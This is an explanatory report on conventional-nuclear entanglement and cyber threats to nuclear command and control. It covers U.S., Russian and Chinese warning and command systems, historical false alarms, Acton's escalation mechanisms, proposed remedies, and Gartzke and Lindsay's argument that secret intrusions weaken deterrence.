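# Conventional-nuclear entanglement and cyber threats to nuclear command and control

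## What nuclear command and control does, and why it is exposed to conventional war

Conventional-nuclear entanglement is the condition in which a state's nuclear forces, or the systems that direct them, share equipment with its conventional forces, are vulnerable to non-nuclear attack, or both. The United States, Russia and China all have some degree of it. A satellite that watches for nuclear missiles may also help to shoot down conventional ones, which gives an enemy in a conventional war a good military reason to destroy it. The state that owns the satellite may mistake its loss for the start of a nuclear attack, and this could lead to a nuclear war that nobody planned. Hacking creates a similar risk, made worse because the victim may not know what the intruder's code is for.

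### The machinery

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, command posts and links through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Some writers add intelligence and use the term C3I for largely the same equipment.

The American system is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, which accumulated over decades without an overall design. The sensors are infrared satellites and large ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland. The main command posts are in the Pentagon and at Strategic Command in Omaha, with aircraft as backup. Phone lines, undersea cables, radios and hardened satellites connect these posts to land-based missiles, missile submarines and bombers.

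The aircraft matter because an enemy knows where the fixed posts are. *The Three-Body Problem*, Eric Edelman's 2026 monograph for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, describes two types. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, stands ready to take off within minutes and direct the forces from the air. The Navy's E-6B relays orders to submarines and can launch the land-based missiles if their control centers stop working.

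Nuclear command and control has to meet what the Pentagon calls an "always/never" requirement. A presidential launch order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one. These goals conflict, because almost anything that makes it easier to launch under bombardment also makes it easier to launch by mistake.

### From a launch to a decision

A missile launched from a silo in Russia would reach the United States in less than thirty minutes. Satellites would detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars would track it through space after the engines burned out. American procedure calls for both kinds of evidence. This rule, known as dual phenomenology, requires two sources that work on different physical principles to detect the same event, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack.

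Officers at the Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado then judge whether the attack is real and what it is aimed at. They pass that judgment to the president and senior commanders, who confer over secure lines. If the president decides to strike, an Emergency Action Message carries the order to the silos, bombers and submarines, where crews authenticate it before acting. Detection, assessment, discussion and transmission must all happen within the same half hour.

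In Edelman's account, the Russian chain is similar in outline. Satellite ground stations send the signal to the command posts of the air defense forces and the General Staff, where duty officers assess it while terminals alert the top military leadership. The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff hold portable terminals called Cheget, and a launch permission counts only if at least two of the three send valid codes. Edelman also judges that Russia relies less on space than the United States does, partly because Russia's warning satellites have been weak for years.

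### Warning can mislead without any attacker

On November 9, 1979, warning screens falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Within eight minutes, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) had concluded that an attack was underway, according to the National Security Archive, whose *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) collects declassified documents on this and other cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape simulating a large Soviet strike, and that the live system sent the data across the nuclear command network. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, attributes the alarm to the "inadvertent introduction of simulated data."

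This was one of several such incidents. GAO listed five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 on which NORAD convened senior officers to assess a possible threat. One began when a radar in Oregon mistook a decaying rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Another involved four missiles that the Soviets had fired from near the Kuril Islands for troop training, one of which seemed for a while to be heading for the United States.

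The last two came from faulty hardware. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that a single component had produced three false warnings in two weeks. After the second, which lasted about half an hour, engineers changed the software to recognize a repeat, but it did not immediately recognize the one that came on June 6. Some bomber crews scrambled and started their engines that day, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

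That nobody fired in these incidents is only partly reassuring. Brown told Carter to expect more false alerts and trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis. But the Union of Concerned Scientists says it helped in November 1979 that relations with Moscow were fairly calm and that the radar sites detected nothing coming. In a war, relations would be terrible, and if an enemy had already hit the radars as part of the conventional fighting, there might be no second set of sensors to check the first.

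### Some terms from nuclear strategy

A state has a *secure second strike* if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A missile submarine on patrol, for example, survives the destruction of its home port, but it can deter an attack only if the order to retaliate can reach it. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023) argues that much of the literature treats a secure second strike as easy to obtain, even though vulnerable command and control can undermine it.

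*Counterforce* means attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and NC3 rather than its cities. An example would be a strike on the missile silos around Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The usual purpose is *damage limitation*, which means reducing the harm one would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying or intercepting the other side's weapons.

A state that fears counterforce can adopt *launch under attack*, which means firing its missiles while the enemy's warheads are still in flight. An American president could do this with the Wyoming missiles, relying on warning from satellites and radars. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate afterward. The choice matters for entanglement because launch under attack cannot work without warning sensors. In *For Better or for Worse*, James Acton (2019) judged that China was contemplating a switch to launch under attack, though more likely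 as a temporary measure in a crisis than as a daily posture.

*Crisis instability* exists when fear of being struck first gives a state reason to strike first. Two rivals that keep all their bombers on a few unprotected airfields are in that position, because whichever waits may have no bombers left. In the debate over NC3, the main form of crisis instability is *use-them-or-lose-them pressure*, the incentive to use nuclear weapons now because the state may soon lose them or lose control over them. Acton's example is a China that relies on launch under attack, loses early-warning equipment to American conventional strikes, and starts to fear that it will lose its missiles too unless it fires them. Whether real leaders would give in to such pressure is disputed.

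### Three routes to nuclear use

In deliberate escalation, a leader who is losing a conventional war orders a limited nuclear strike, believing it will make the enemy stop. Accidental use can happen without a war, when a malfunction, an unauthorized act or a false alarm sets off a weapon or a launch. If Carter had launched in response to the 1979 tape, that would have been accidental use, even though he would have given the order himself.

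Inadvertent escalation is nuclear use that results from the conduct of a conventional war, though neither side set out to cause it. Someone still chooses to use the weapon, but does so because the war has created a situation nobody chose, in which using it seems necessary.

The idea comes from Barry Posen, who argued in a 1982 article on NATO's northern flank, and again in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, that ordinary NATO operations could wear down Soviet nuclear forces as a side effect. For example, navies hunting Soviet attack submarines in northern waters would be operating where the Soviets kept their missile submarines, and Moscow might conclude that NATO was after its deterrent. Caitlin Talmadge applied the argument to China in 2017, asking whether Beijing might read an American conventional campaign, with its strikes on submarines, missile units and command links, as the start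 of a counterforce attack. The Atlantic Council (2021) ranks both works, along with Acton's 2018 article, among the most important contributions to the subject.

Posen and Talmadge focused mostly on what the United States and its allies might do to others. James Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities*, pointed out that Chinese or Russian strikes on American systems could start the same kind of spiral, which analysts had scarcely considered since the Cold War.

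### Shared is one thing, vulnerable is another

Acton defines the entanglement of NC3 by two properties. Equipment may be dual-use, meaning it serves both nuclear and conventional operations, and it may be vulnerable to non-nuclear attack. It can have either property without the other. A satellite that only watches for nuclear launches is not dual-use, but a conventional anti-satellite missile could still destroy it. A deep bunker from which a general staff runs both its nuclear and conventional forces is dual-use, but it may be safe if no conventional bomb can reach it.

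The distinction is useful because sharing gives an enemy a conventional motive to attack, while vulnerability gives it the means. An enemy has little motive to attack the dedicated satellite and no means of attacking the bunker. The problem is worst when a system is both shared and vulnerable. The standard example is the American early-warning satellites, which would detect a nuclear strike but also cue defenses against conventional missiles, and weapons now exist that can threaten them.

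Other writers define entanglement more broadly. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) includes weapons that can carry either kind of warhead, such as China's DF-26 missile, and nuclear and conventional units that share a base. An attacker aiming at a conventionally armed missile might destroy a nuclear-armed one of the same type by mistake. Most of the debate since 2018, however, has been about sensors and communications.

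### Why the exposure has grown

Acton attributes the growth of the problem to four developments, the most obvious of which is better non-nuclear weapons. Anti-satellite weapons, precise long-range munitions and cyberweapons can now reach equipment that distance or altitude used to protect. He wrote in 2019 that Russia and China were developing ways to strike satellites in the very high orbits used by the key warning and communication satellites.

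Militaries have also come to rely more on dual-use equipment. American communication satellites carry traffic for both nuclear and conventional forces. Russian warning radars can track objects in space, so they might help Moscow attack American satellites. This gives Washington a reason to strike the radars even in a conventional war. China's air-defense radars help protect both kinds of force.

Budget cuts after the Cold War removed backups from the American system, and one of two radio networks for reaching missile submarines has shut down, according to The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, which draws on Acton's work. With fewer backups, each loss matters more, and Acton (2018) argued in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that even limited strikes on warning equipment could impair America's ability to monitor a nuclear attack. Acton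 found too little public information to tell whether Russia and China have also cut backups.

All three countries' war plans also appear to put growing weight on attacking the other side's command systems, including dual-use ones, early in a conventional war. NATO keeps few troops in the Baltic states and counts on rapid reinforcement, so Acton expects that in a war there the United States would probably launch conventional strikes deep inside Russia, including on command systems, to give reinforcements time to arrive. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that the American style of conventional war makes attacks on an adversary's NC3 more likely even when Washington is trying to prevent escalation. The evidence on war plans is weaker than the evidence on hardware, because outsiders rarely see the plans and must infer them from doctrine and procurement.

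### Modernization as of 2026

The United States is now replacing much of this equipment. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that NC3 alone will cost $154 billion over ten years. Edelman cites this figure but calls it debatable, and thinks age is perhaps the biggest single strain on the system. Until about 2019, the network that transmits launch orders used floppy disks from the 1970s. Small aircraft fleets also have few spares. In 2019, two separate mishaps, one of them a bird strike, each took an E-6B out of service.

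| Function | In service | Successor | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting launches | SBIRS infrared satellites | Next-Gen OPIR | First launch slipped to 2026, polar satellites due in 2028 |
| Protected communications | AEHF satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | Initial capability by 2032 |
| Airborne command post | E-4B | E-4C | Mid to late 2030s per Cortino and Murphy; no date per Edelman |
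| Relay to submarines | E-6B | E-130J | Late 2020s per Cortino and Murphy; Edelman has the E-6B flying until 2038 |

Cortino and Murphy report cost and schedule overruns across the modernization program. They also describe divided responsibility, which the Pentagon only partly fixed in 2018 when it put the head of Strategic Command in charge of the whole enterprise. In March 2026 Robert Kadlec, an assistant secretary of war, told a House subcommittee about the "immense" strains of modernizing the forces and their command system at the same time (testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

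New equipment will not necessarily be less entangled. Old machines are hard to maintain, but some are also hard to hack, and Cortino and Murphy note that the replacements rely on internet-like networks whose performance in a badly damaged system may be untested. Acton complained in 2018 that the Pentagon had little interest in rethinking its dependence on a small number of very capable dual-use satellites. General Chance Saltzman of the Space Force, quoted in Hays and Mineiro's *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (2024), has since raised the idea of spreading nuclear command across 400 satellites, so that an attacker would have to shoot down a great many of them. That would make the system much less vulnerable, but it would not stop nuclear and conventional forces from sharing satellites. If they did, an enemy would still have a conventional reason to attack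 the satellites, and jamming or hacking might reach many at a time.

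## How attacks on dual-use warning and command systems could lead to nuclear use

Acton's 2018 article *Escalation Through Entanglement* gives the most detailed account of how attacks on satellites and radars could turn a conventional war nuclear. It argues that each side in such a war has sound military reasons to attack equipment that also serves the other's nuclear forces. These attacks weaken the victim's ability to detect a nuclear strike or to order one. The victim may then misjudge the attacker's purpose, or fear the effects regardless of that purpose.

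Acton uses the term *incidental attacks* for non-nuclear attacks on dual-use assets that aim to hurt conventional operations but also degrade nuclear ones. The attacker hits its intended target, but the harm to nuclear operations is a side effect.

The claim about motives has good support. Peczeli and Bahney (2021), like Acton, find that American, Russian and Chinese doctrine all call for attacks on command systems in a conventional war. The worry is also fairly old. Acton's *Why Is Nuclear Entanglement So Dangerous?* (2019) traces the word "entanglement" to the political scientist John Steinbruner, who pointed out in 2000 that Russia's warning radars would be close to any fighting in Central Europe.

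A near miss in 1995 shows how losing early-warning satellites could harm nuclear operations. Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and took it for a possible American submarine-launched missile. The Carnegie volume *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) reports that many analysts credit Russia's early-warning satellites with exposing the mistake. Without working satellites, the Russians would have had less to check the radars against.

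How leaders would react is much harder to establish, because no two nuclear powers have fought the kind of war Acton considers. He describes three ways such attacks could lead to nuclear use.

| Mechanism | Likely attacker and victim | What the victim fears |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted warning | China or Russia attacks the United States | The enemy is about to use nuclear weapons |
| Damage-limitation window | China or Russia attacks the United States | It will soon be too late to destroy the enemy's missiles |
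| Crisis instability | The United States attacks China or Russia | It is about to lose its own nuclear forces |

Only crisis instability is use-them-or-lose-them pressure, because only there does the victim expect to lose its own weapons.

### Misinterpreted warning

Suppose Russia is at war with NATO and is firing conventional ballistic missiles at targets in Europe, but American defenses keep shooting them down. Those defenses get their first alert from early-warning satellites, and an earlier alert lets a battery of interceptors protect a larger area. Russia could therefore get more of its missiles through by attacking the satellites, and its leaders would see this as an ordinary conventional move.

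Washington might interpret a Russian attack on dual-use warning satellites as preparation for a limited nuclear strike on the United States. These satellites would also detect a nuclear launch and cue the defenses that protect the American homeland against a small nuclear attack. If Moscow were planning such a strike, it would want to disable those defenses first. American officials would have evidence that fit both a conventional and a nuclear purpose, and they might not have long to choose between them.

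The radars matter less in this example. Acton judged in 2019 that only one of the large American warning radars, the one at Fylingdales in England, was likely to play a significant part in defending against conventional ballistic missiles. He expects other radars to take on that role, and become targets too, as those missiles gain range.

The Russian chapter of the 2017 volume only partly supports this scenario. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, who wrote it, think Russia could strike the radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska with conventional weapons. But they expect, though not with certainty, that both sides would leave early-warning satellites alone in a conventional war, since Moscow believes that Washington understands the danger. In their view, both sides would treat communication satellites as acceptable targets. Some of these share a very high orbit with the warning satellites,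 so they see a very high probability that an attacker would destroy a few warning satellites by mistake.

The evidence of the motive is more direct for China. Zhao and Li, who interviewed Chinese specialists for the Chinese chapter, report that some favor destroying American early-warning satellites in a war over Taiwan so that Chinese conventional missiles can get through. These specialists expect that Washington would not mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war, because China could not hope to disarm the United States. Zhao and Li point out that this reasoning overlooks the possibility of a small nuclear strike meant to frighten rather than disarm.

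Most of the experts interviewed nevertheless doubted that anti-satellite weapons would give China a decisive advantage. The United States may therefore overestimate China's willingness to use them. That overestimate could itself be dangerous, because American commanders who saw anti-satellite units moving might strike them before China had decided whether to attack.

### The damage-limitation window

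American leaders could feel pressure to act even if they did not believe a nuclear attack was coming. U.S. strategy includes plans for damage limitation, which requires sensors that can find mobile launchers and guide interceptors. If China began to destroy those sensors during a conventional war, American leaders might conclude that they had to act immediately because they would be unable to limit damage if the war later turned nuclear. Acton thinks the fear of such attacks alone could create this pressure.

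In a preface he added after publication, Acton wrote that damage limitation would almost certainly fail against either Russia or China. Leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not know how unlikely it was to work.

This is probably the least convincing of the mechanisms, since it requires a president to take enormous risks to preserve a capability that the United States does not really have. Like use-them-or-lose-them pressure, it involves a deadline, but Washington would be losing a chance to destroy Chinese or Russian weapons. It would still have its own weapons, including those on submarines at sea.

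### Crisis instability

The United States might, for example, bomb Russia's early-warning radars to keep them from guiding attacks on American satellites. Russia might take this as the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces.

Russian leaders already worry about such a campaign. President Putin spoke in 2015 of a "first disarming strike" with conventional weapons, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin claimed that such a strike could destroy 90 percent of Russia's strategic forces within hours. Arbatov and colleagues think this is greatly exaggerated. They cite Russian calculations that an attacker would need 14 cruise missiles, each accurate to 5 meters, to be 95 percent sure of destroying one missile silo. With missiles accurate to 8 meters, the attacker would need 35 per silo, or 3,150 for the roughly 90 silos at one base. That is about half the Tomahawk missiles the United States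 might have had by 2020, according to unconfirmed reports.

The fear matters even if it is unfounded, because many of Russia's warheads sit on missiles in fixed silos and Moscow relies heavily on being able to launch them before an attack arrives. According to Arbatov and colleagues, the loss of its warning satellites could lead Russia to begin the launch sequence. It would then probably hold the missiles until ground radars confirmed an attack or the enemy destroyed those radars. An American strike on a radar for purely conventional reasons could therefore meet the last condition for a launch.

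China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and nearly all Chinese analysts trust the pledge. Zhao and Li add that a hasty launch is unlikely because China's top leaders would probably decide as a group and its commanders tend to avoid bold action without orders. Foreign experts are more skeptical, especially about what Beijing would do if conventional weapons were destroying its nuclear forces. Even if China kept its pledge, it might move its mobile missiles out of their bases to protect them, and Washington could mistake this for preparations to fire.

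The United States does not currently fear that China or Russia could disarm it, so crisis instability would put little pressure on it to use nuclear weapons if its own systems were attacked. Acton and colleagues note that this could change if the links to its nuclear forces became vulnerable.

### Spying that looks like an attack

Preparing a cyberattack can look like spying, a problem that bombs and missiles mostly do not have. An intruder usually has to get inside a computer network and look around before attacking it, and a spy does the same. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) concludes that the network's operators often cannot distinguish the two. They may strike first because they correctly expect an attack, or because they have mistaken a spy for an attacker.

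In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) explains why a careful investigation of malware might not rule out an attack. Working out what the malware does takes time, and a crisis may move faster. Even if analysts establish that the code can only copy data, the weakness that let it in remains until they find and repair it. The intruder could use the same weakness to deliver destructive code.

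Learning that the intruder was only a spy would not necessarily be reassuring either. A country that hides missile launchers from satellites does not usually know whether the camouflage has worked. But if it finds an intruder in its nuclear command network, it knows that some of its defenses have failed, and it may fear that the enemy now has the launchers' locations. Yet the spying could have been entirely defensive, because each side has good reason to watch the other for signs of a launch.

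Acton also describes how a country could wrongly conclude that its enemy had hacked its nuclear systems. Malware aimed at a conventional network might spread to a nuclear one, because the two may connect at weapons that can carry either kind of warhead, which every nuclear-armed state except Britain has. The victim might also blame the wrong country. Americans were preparing to bomb Iraq in February 1998 when they discovered a break-in to military networks, and White House official Richard Clarke recalled that they "assumed" Baghdad was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

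In a war, officers might well suspect hacking when equipment had just broken, particularly if they would otherwise have to take the blame. In 2010, a technical fault cut contact with fifty nuclear missiles at Warren Air Force Base, and Chinese military experts later discussed whether an enemy could cause something similar on purpose.

Separating nuclear from conventional equipment would not remove these dangers, because a hacker can also enter a network that serves only nuclear forces. Some of the experts whom Zhao and Li interviewed objected that the argument rests on deduction rather than evidence, and that states have rarely answered a cyberattack with military force. This objection is reasonable for cyberattacks in general, but it is weaker for an intrusion into nuclear command during a war, for which there is no real track record. Russian specialists disagree about how exposed their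 own system is. Arbatov and his co-authors thought that isolation and heavy protection probably kept Russia's nuclear command safe from hackers, though they considered its radio links to satellites more vulnerable. Another Russian scholar, Sergey Rogov, warned in 2016 that cyberweapons might paralyze the whole command system.

### Threats and alerts before nuclear use

Acton thinks the loss of a satellite would be more likely to lead the United States to threaten nuclear use if the attacks continued, or to bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside China or Russia, than to launch nuclear weapons immediately. Such strikes would be especially escalatory if Washington had previously avoided them to keep the war limited. China or Russia might make its own nuclear threats or disperse its mobile missiles. If any country did use nuclear weapons, he expects a limited strike intended to scare the enemy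 into backing down, rather than an attempt to disarm it.

This makes the theory more believable than one in which a single damaged radar starts a nuclear war, but also harder to test, because the path to nuclear use runs through several decisions and leaders could stop at any of them. Critics such as Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa doubt that leaders would go on to use nuclear weapons.

The U.S. government has tried to deter such attacks by threatening a nuclear response. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after "non-nuclear strategic attacks," including attacks on NC3. Acton called this threat disproportionate and warned that adversaries might dismiss it as bluster. He thought milder language could make them more aware of the danger. If an enemy destroyed an NC3 satellite despite the threat, the president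 would have to choose between nuclear retaliation and visibly backing down.

The Biden administration's 2022 review no longer singled out command and control in this way, but it kept a nuclear response available for a narrow range of unspecified, very serious non-nuclear attacks. The United States has still not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, so an adversary cannot safely assume that the 2018 threat no longer applies.

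### Radars under fire in Russia and Qatar

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar near Armavir in southern Russia. A few days later, Ukraine sent a drone toward another near Orsk, close to the Kazakh border. The Washington Post reported that American officials worried that Moscow might think its nuclear deterrent was under threat. The Americans said these radars had not supported the war in Ukraine, while a Ukrainian official said Russia used them to track Ukrainian weapons.

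Russia's published policy at the time allowed nuclear use in response to attacks on critical sites if the damage would undermine its ability to retaliate. A warning radar could plausibly have counted as such a site, yet Russia did not use nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that losing a radar does not by itself lead a nuclear power to use them.

The Ukrainian case is weaker evidence about a war with the United States. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to think that Kyiv was clearing the way for a nuclear strike. Russia also had other radars. In the launch procedure that Arbatov and colleagues describe, the loss of radars matters after something has happened to the satellites, which Ukraine had not attacked.

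Early in its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged an AN/FPS-132 radar in Qatar. This attack is closer to Acton's example in one respect. Iran had a clear conventional reason to attack the radar because it helped to detect ballistic missiles. Russia has a similar reason in Acton's hypothetical, in which its missiles keep getting shot down.

The radar belonged to Qatar, which bought it from the United States under a sale that Washington announced in 2013, so reports that the United States had lost one of its own strategic warning radars were misleading. It is the same type as the big American warning radars, but it was mainly used to watch for missiles in the Gulf region and support the defenses there. For warning of an attack on its own territory, the United States relies on sites in North America, Greenland and Britain.

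Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so Washington could not reasonably have mistaken the attack for preparation for an Iranian nuclear strike. The case shows that a country under fire will attack warning radars that help stop its missiles, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a nuclear-armed victim would misread a nuclear-armed attacker.

### Remedies and what they cost

Acton's cheapest proposal is to put a senior Pentagon official in charge of reducing the risk of inadvertent escalation, which Acton found was often no single office's responsibility. The official would probably be the undersecretary for policy, who already reviews war plans. They would teach commanders how they and an enemy might misread each other's attacks. Awareness would not always be enough, so to have much effect, the official would sometimes have to change a war plan or a purchase that the military wanted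 for other reasons.

Changing the equipment is more expensive. An enemy would have less reason to attack satellites in a conventional war if they served only nuclear forces, but the United States would have to buy more satellites to do the same work. Larger numbers of simpler satellites would make each loss less serious. SMA's *Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), a summary of a talk by Acton, warns that the aims of making attacks less likely and making them less harmful often conflict. If losing a single shared satellite hardly matters to nuclear operations, an enemy may feel freer to shoot at it.

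Russia and China have their own reasons to keep nuclear and conventional systems mixed. Acton and colleagues expect cost to be a significant barrier to separation for Russia. According to Zhao and Li, China did not originally mix its forces to shield the conventional ones, but it has since noticed that an enemy might hesitate to attack conventional missiles if it could hit nuclear ones by mistake. Separating the forces would give up that protection. Many Chinese experts also blame the danger on America's readiness to launch under attack and think Washington should fix it. Some suspect that American talk of escalation is a way to hold back China's military modernization.

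NATO could also reduce its need to strike command systems deep inside Russia by keeping more troops in the Baltic states. Acton sees this as a real advantage but accepts that Moscow would find the troops provocative.

He has also suggested an agreement not to test anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude. Existing missile-defense interceptors appear unable to reach the high orbits of the most important warning and communication satellites, so governments could restrict the weapons that threaten those satellites without giving up missile defense. But Russia and China would have to stop testing such weapons at a time when they trust Washington very little.

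A ban on hacking one another's nuclear command systems would be harder still. Nobody could verify it by inspection, although Acton thinks the fear of discovery and retaliation in kind might lead states to comply. The parties would have to decide which dual-use networks it covered. They would also have to give up a source of intelligence that might reassure them in a crisis that the other side was not preparing to launch. As a smaller step, Acton proposes that states assure each other that only a president or prime minister can approve such an operation. He is somewhat encouraged by the 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Three years later, American counterintelligence officials reported less Chinese activity than before the deal, though it had not stopped.

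## Why secret cyber operations against nuclear command could weaken deterrence

A cyber operation that secretly disables part of a nuclear command system could be more dangerous than one that is detected, because a government that does not know its weapons have stopped working will keep relying on them in a crisis. Most of the dangers Acton describes begin when a country notices a problem. Russia, for example, might lose a radar or find an intruder in its network, and then have to guess what the United States will do next.

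### What hackers might do to nuclear weapons

*Hacking the bomb* (Futter, 2018) separates several threats that other writers tend to lump together. Hackers might steal secrets or sabotage equipment. They might also interfere with a command system to cause a launch, which would violate the "never" half of the "always/never" requirement, or to prevent one, which would violate the "always" half. A state would usually want to stop its enemy's weapons from working, while a terrorist group would have more reason to cause a launch.

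Jon Lindsay's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) finds that a hacker could cause an unauthorized nuclear launch only under strong assumptions. The hacker would need a reason to want a nuclear war and would have to get past safeguards that exist to prevent such a launch. This scenario still gets the most attention. In 2016 Futter quoted the Global Zero Commission on Nuclear Risk Reduction, which asked whether outsiders could fake the warning of an attack or even send launch orders to crews.

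*Managing the Cyber Nuclear Nexus* (2019) points out that most cyberattacks are nuisance, crime, political protest or spying, and that only some of these bear directly on nuclear weapons. The threat that matters most for deterrence is a capable state secretly working to stop a rival's weapons from launching.

According to Taheran (2018), in *December 2018 Books of Note*, Futter argues that a norm of hacking nuclear weapons would be very dangerous. One reason is that a country that hacks its rivals' nuclear systems is in a weak position to object when they hack back, and the United States has a large and aging system to protect.

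Lindsay cites a 2017 New York Times report that the United States may have used cyber and electronic operations to interfere with North Korea's missile systems. He expects that if North Korea discovered such an operation, it would improve its defenses and go into the next crisis both more confident and more mistrustful.

### Why a hidden advantage is hard to bargain with

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay (2016) argue that secrecy itself is the problem in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, published in the Journal of Cybersecurity in 2017. They start from a common theory of why wars happen. Fighting takes lives and money, so two rivals would usually do better to agree in advance on roughly what a war would have settled. They may fail to agree if they have different expectations about who would win or how great the losses would be. Deterrence therefore depends on both sides having similar expectations about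 how a war would go.

A country can show off its nuclear weapons without making them much less effective. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. Knowing about the missiles did not help the Americans much, since even one that got through could destroy a capital city. Most other weapons lose more of their value as the enemy learns about them.

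Cyber operations are especially hard to use as a deterrent because revealing them helps a rival defend against them. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A state that threatened a rival with a similar intrusion would have to give enough detail to avoid sounding like it was bluffing, and the rival could use that detail to work out what to fix.

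A state cannot prove that it has a cyber advantage without giving the target the means to remove it. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the *cyber commitment problem* and compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not reveal its plan of attack to frighten the United States into a deal, because the Americans would then have dispersed their fleet.

Suppose two nuclear-armed states get into a crisis after one has secretly disabled the other's nuclear command system. Each stands firm and expects the other to back down. The attacker does so because it believes it could fight and suffer little retaliation, and the target because it believes that its weapons work and that the attacker knows this.

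This example uses invented numbers, not Gartzke and Lindsay's. A strong state and a weak state are in a dispute over something worth 1. The strong state would win a war with probability 0.9, but successful nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 10. If *p* is the probability that retaliation succeeds, the expected value of war to the strong state is 0.9 − 10*p*.

When the weak state's weapons work, *p* is 0.9 and war is worth −8.1 to the strong state. The strong state will not fight, so the weak state offers it nothing. A hidden intrusion then cuts *p* to 0.02, which raises the value of war to 0.7. The strong state would now rather fight than accept less than 0.7 of the prize.

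A deal could still suit both sides. The weak state has only a 0.1 chance of winning, so it would do better to give up 0.8 and keep 0.2 than to fight. But it still thinks *p* is 0.9, so it offers nothing. If the strong state proved the intrusion was real, the weak state would repair the fault and *p* would return to 0.9. The weak state would then again have no reason to offer anything.

The intrusion makes war worthwhile only if it lowers *p* below 0.09. If the strong state believes *p* is 0.02 but it is really 0.3, the war it starts is worth −2.1. Lindsay lists this kind of overconfidence as a separate danger. If the loss from retaliation were 100 instead of 10, war would be worth −1.1 even with *p* at 0.02. A president who thought that losing one city would be far worse than losing the dispute would therefore need to be almost certain that the intrusion had worked. The strong state might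 still refuse to back down, and a crisis can escalate even if nobody has decided that war is worthwhile.

An ally that relies on another country for nuclear protection might also take risks it would avoid if it knew that the protection had failed. If instead its protector had the secret advantage, the protector might seem reckless and frighten the ally.

One weakness of the argument is its premise that nuclear forces are visible. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that mobile launchers and missile defenses make an arsenal harder to judge. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and North Korea hides much about its own. In those cases, a secret intrusion would add to existing uncertainty, so it is harder to say how much difference the intrusion would make.

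### Six combinations of intrusion and detection

Whether an intrusion leads to war depends partly on what the target finds out and whether it can do anything about it. The 2016 draft of the article sorts the possibilities in a crisis as follows, with "use-lose" short for use-them-or-lose-them pressure.

| What the target does | NC3 not compromised | NC3 compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | Deterrence | War |
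| Detects an intrusion but cannot repair it | Bluff (or use-lose) | Coercion (or use-lose) |
| Detects an intrusion and repairs it | Spiral | Spiral |

If nobody has broken into the target's nuclear command system and the target does not wrongly believe that someone has, both sides judge the balance correctly and deterrence should hold. If someone has broken in without the target knowing, the two sides judge the balance differently. Gartzke and Lindsay label this case "war," meaning that war becomes more likely, not certain.

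A target that finds a real intrusion but cannot fix it quickly learns that it is weaker than it thought. The attacker may be able to force concessions for a short time, but the target could go back on the deal once it had repaired its system. If the target wrongly believes there has been an intrusion, its adversary can get the same concessions by bluffing. In either case, leaders willing to take large risks might use their weapons instead of giving in.

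When the target repairs the fault in its nuclear command system, it restores the nuclear balance but still believes that its rival was trying to disarm it. That belief can make this crisis or the next one worse, even if the intruder was only spying or there was no intruder.

In Gartzke and Lindsay's account, the worst case is one in which the target does not know that its command system has failed, and so feels no pressure to use its weapons before it loses them. They think earlier writers concentrated too much on attacks that the target can see. A government that learns its command system has failed might panic, but it might also decide that this is a bad time to fight.

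Lindsay later listed 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation and concluded that only the cyber commitment problem clearly works through rational calculation. Damage limitation and the attacker's fear of losing its cyber access might also be rational under extra assumptions. He wrote that using weapons for fear of losing them is "not strictly a rational move," because a worsening military position and the prospect of retaliation should make negotiation more attractive. Most of the other routes require misperception, confusion or a malfunction. This does not make them unlikely, since frightened and exhausted people make mistakes, but clear thinking would help. It might not help against a hidden intrusion, because the target would be reasoning correctly from false information.

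### Why unequal rivals are the most dangerous

Gartzke and Lindsay expect the greatest danger when a strong state faces a much weaker one, and their main example is the United States and North Korea. The United States is better at breaking into networks, and North Korea is probably worse at detecting intrusions. North Korea's arsenal is also small, so American damage limitation would be more likely to succeed there than against Russia. These advantages make hacking North Korea's NC3 very tempting as insurance in case deterrence fails.

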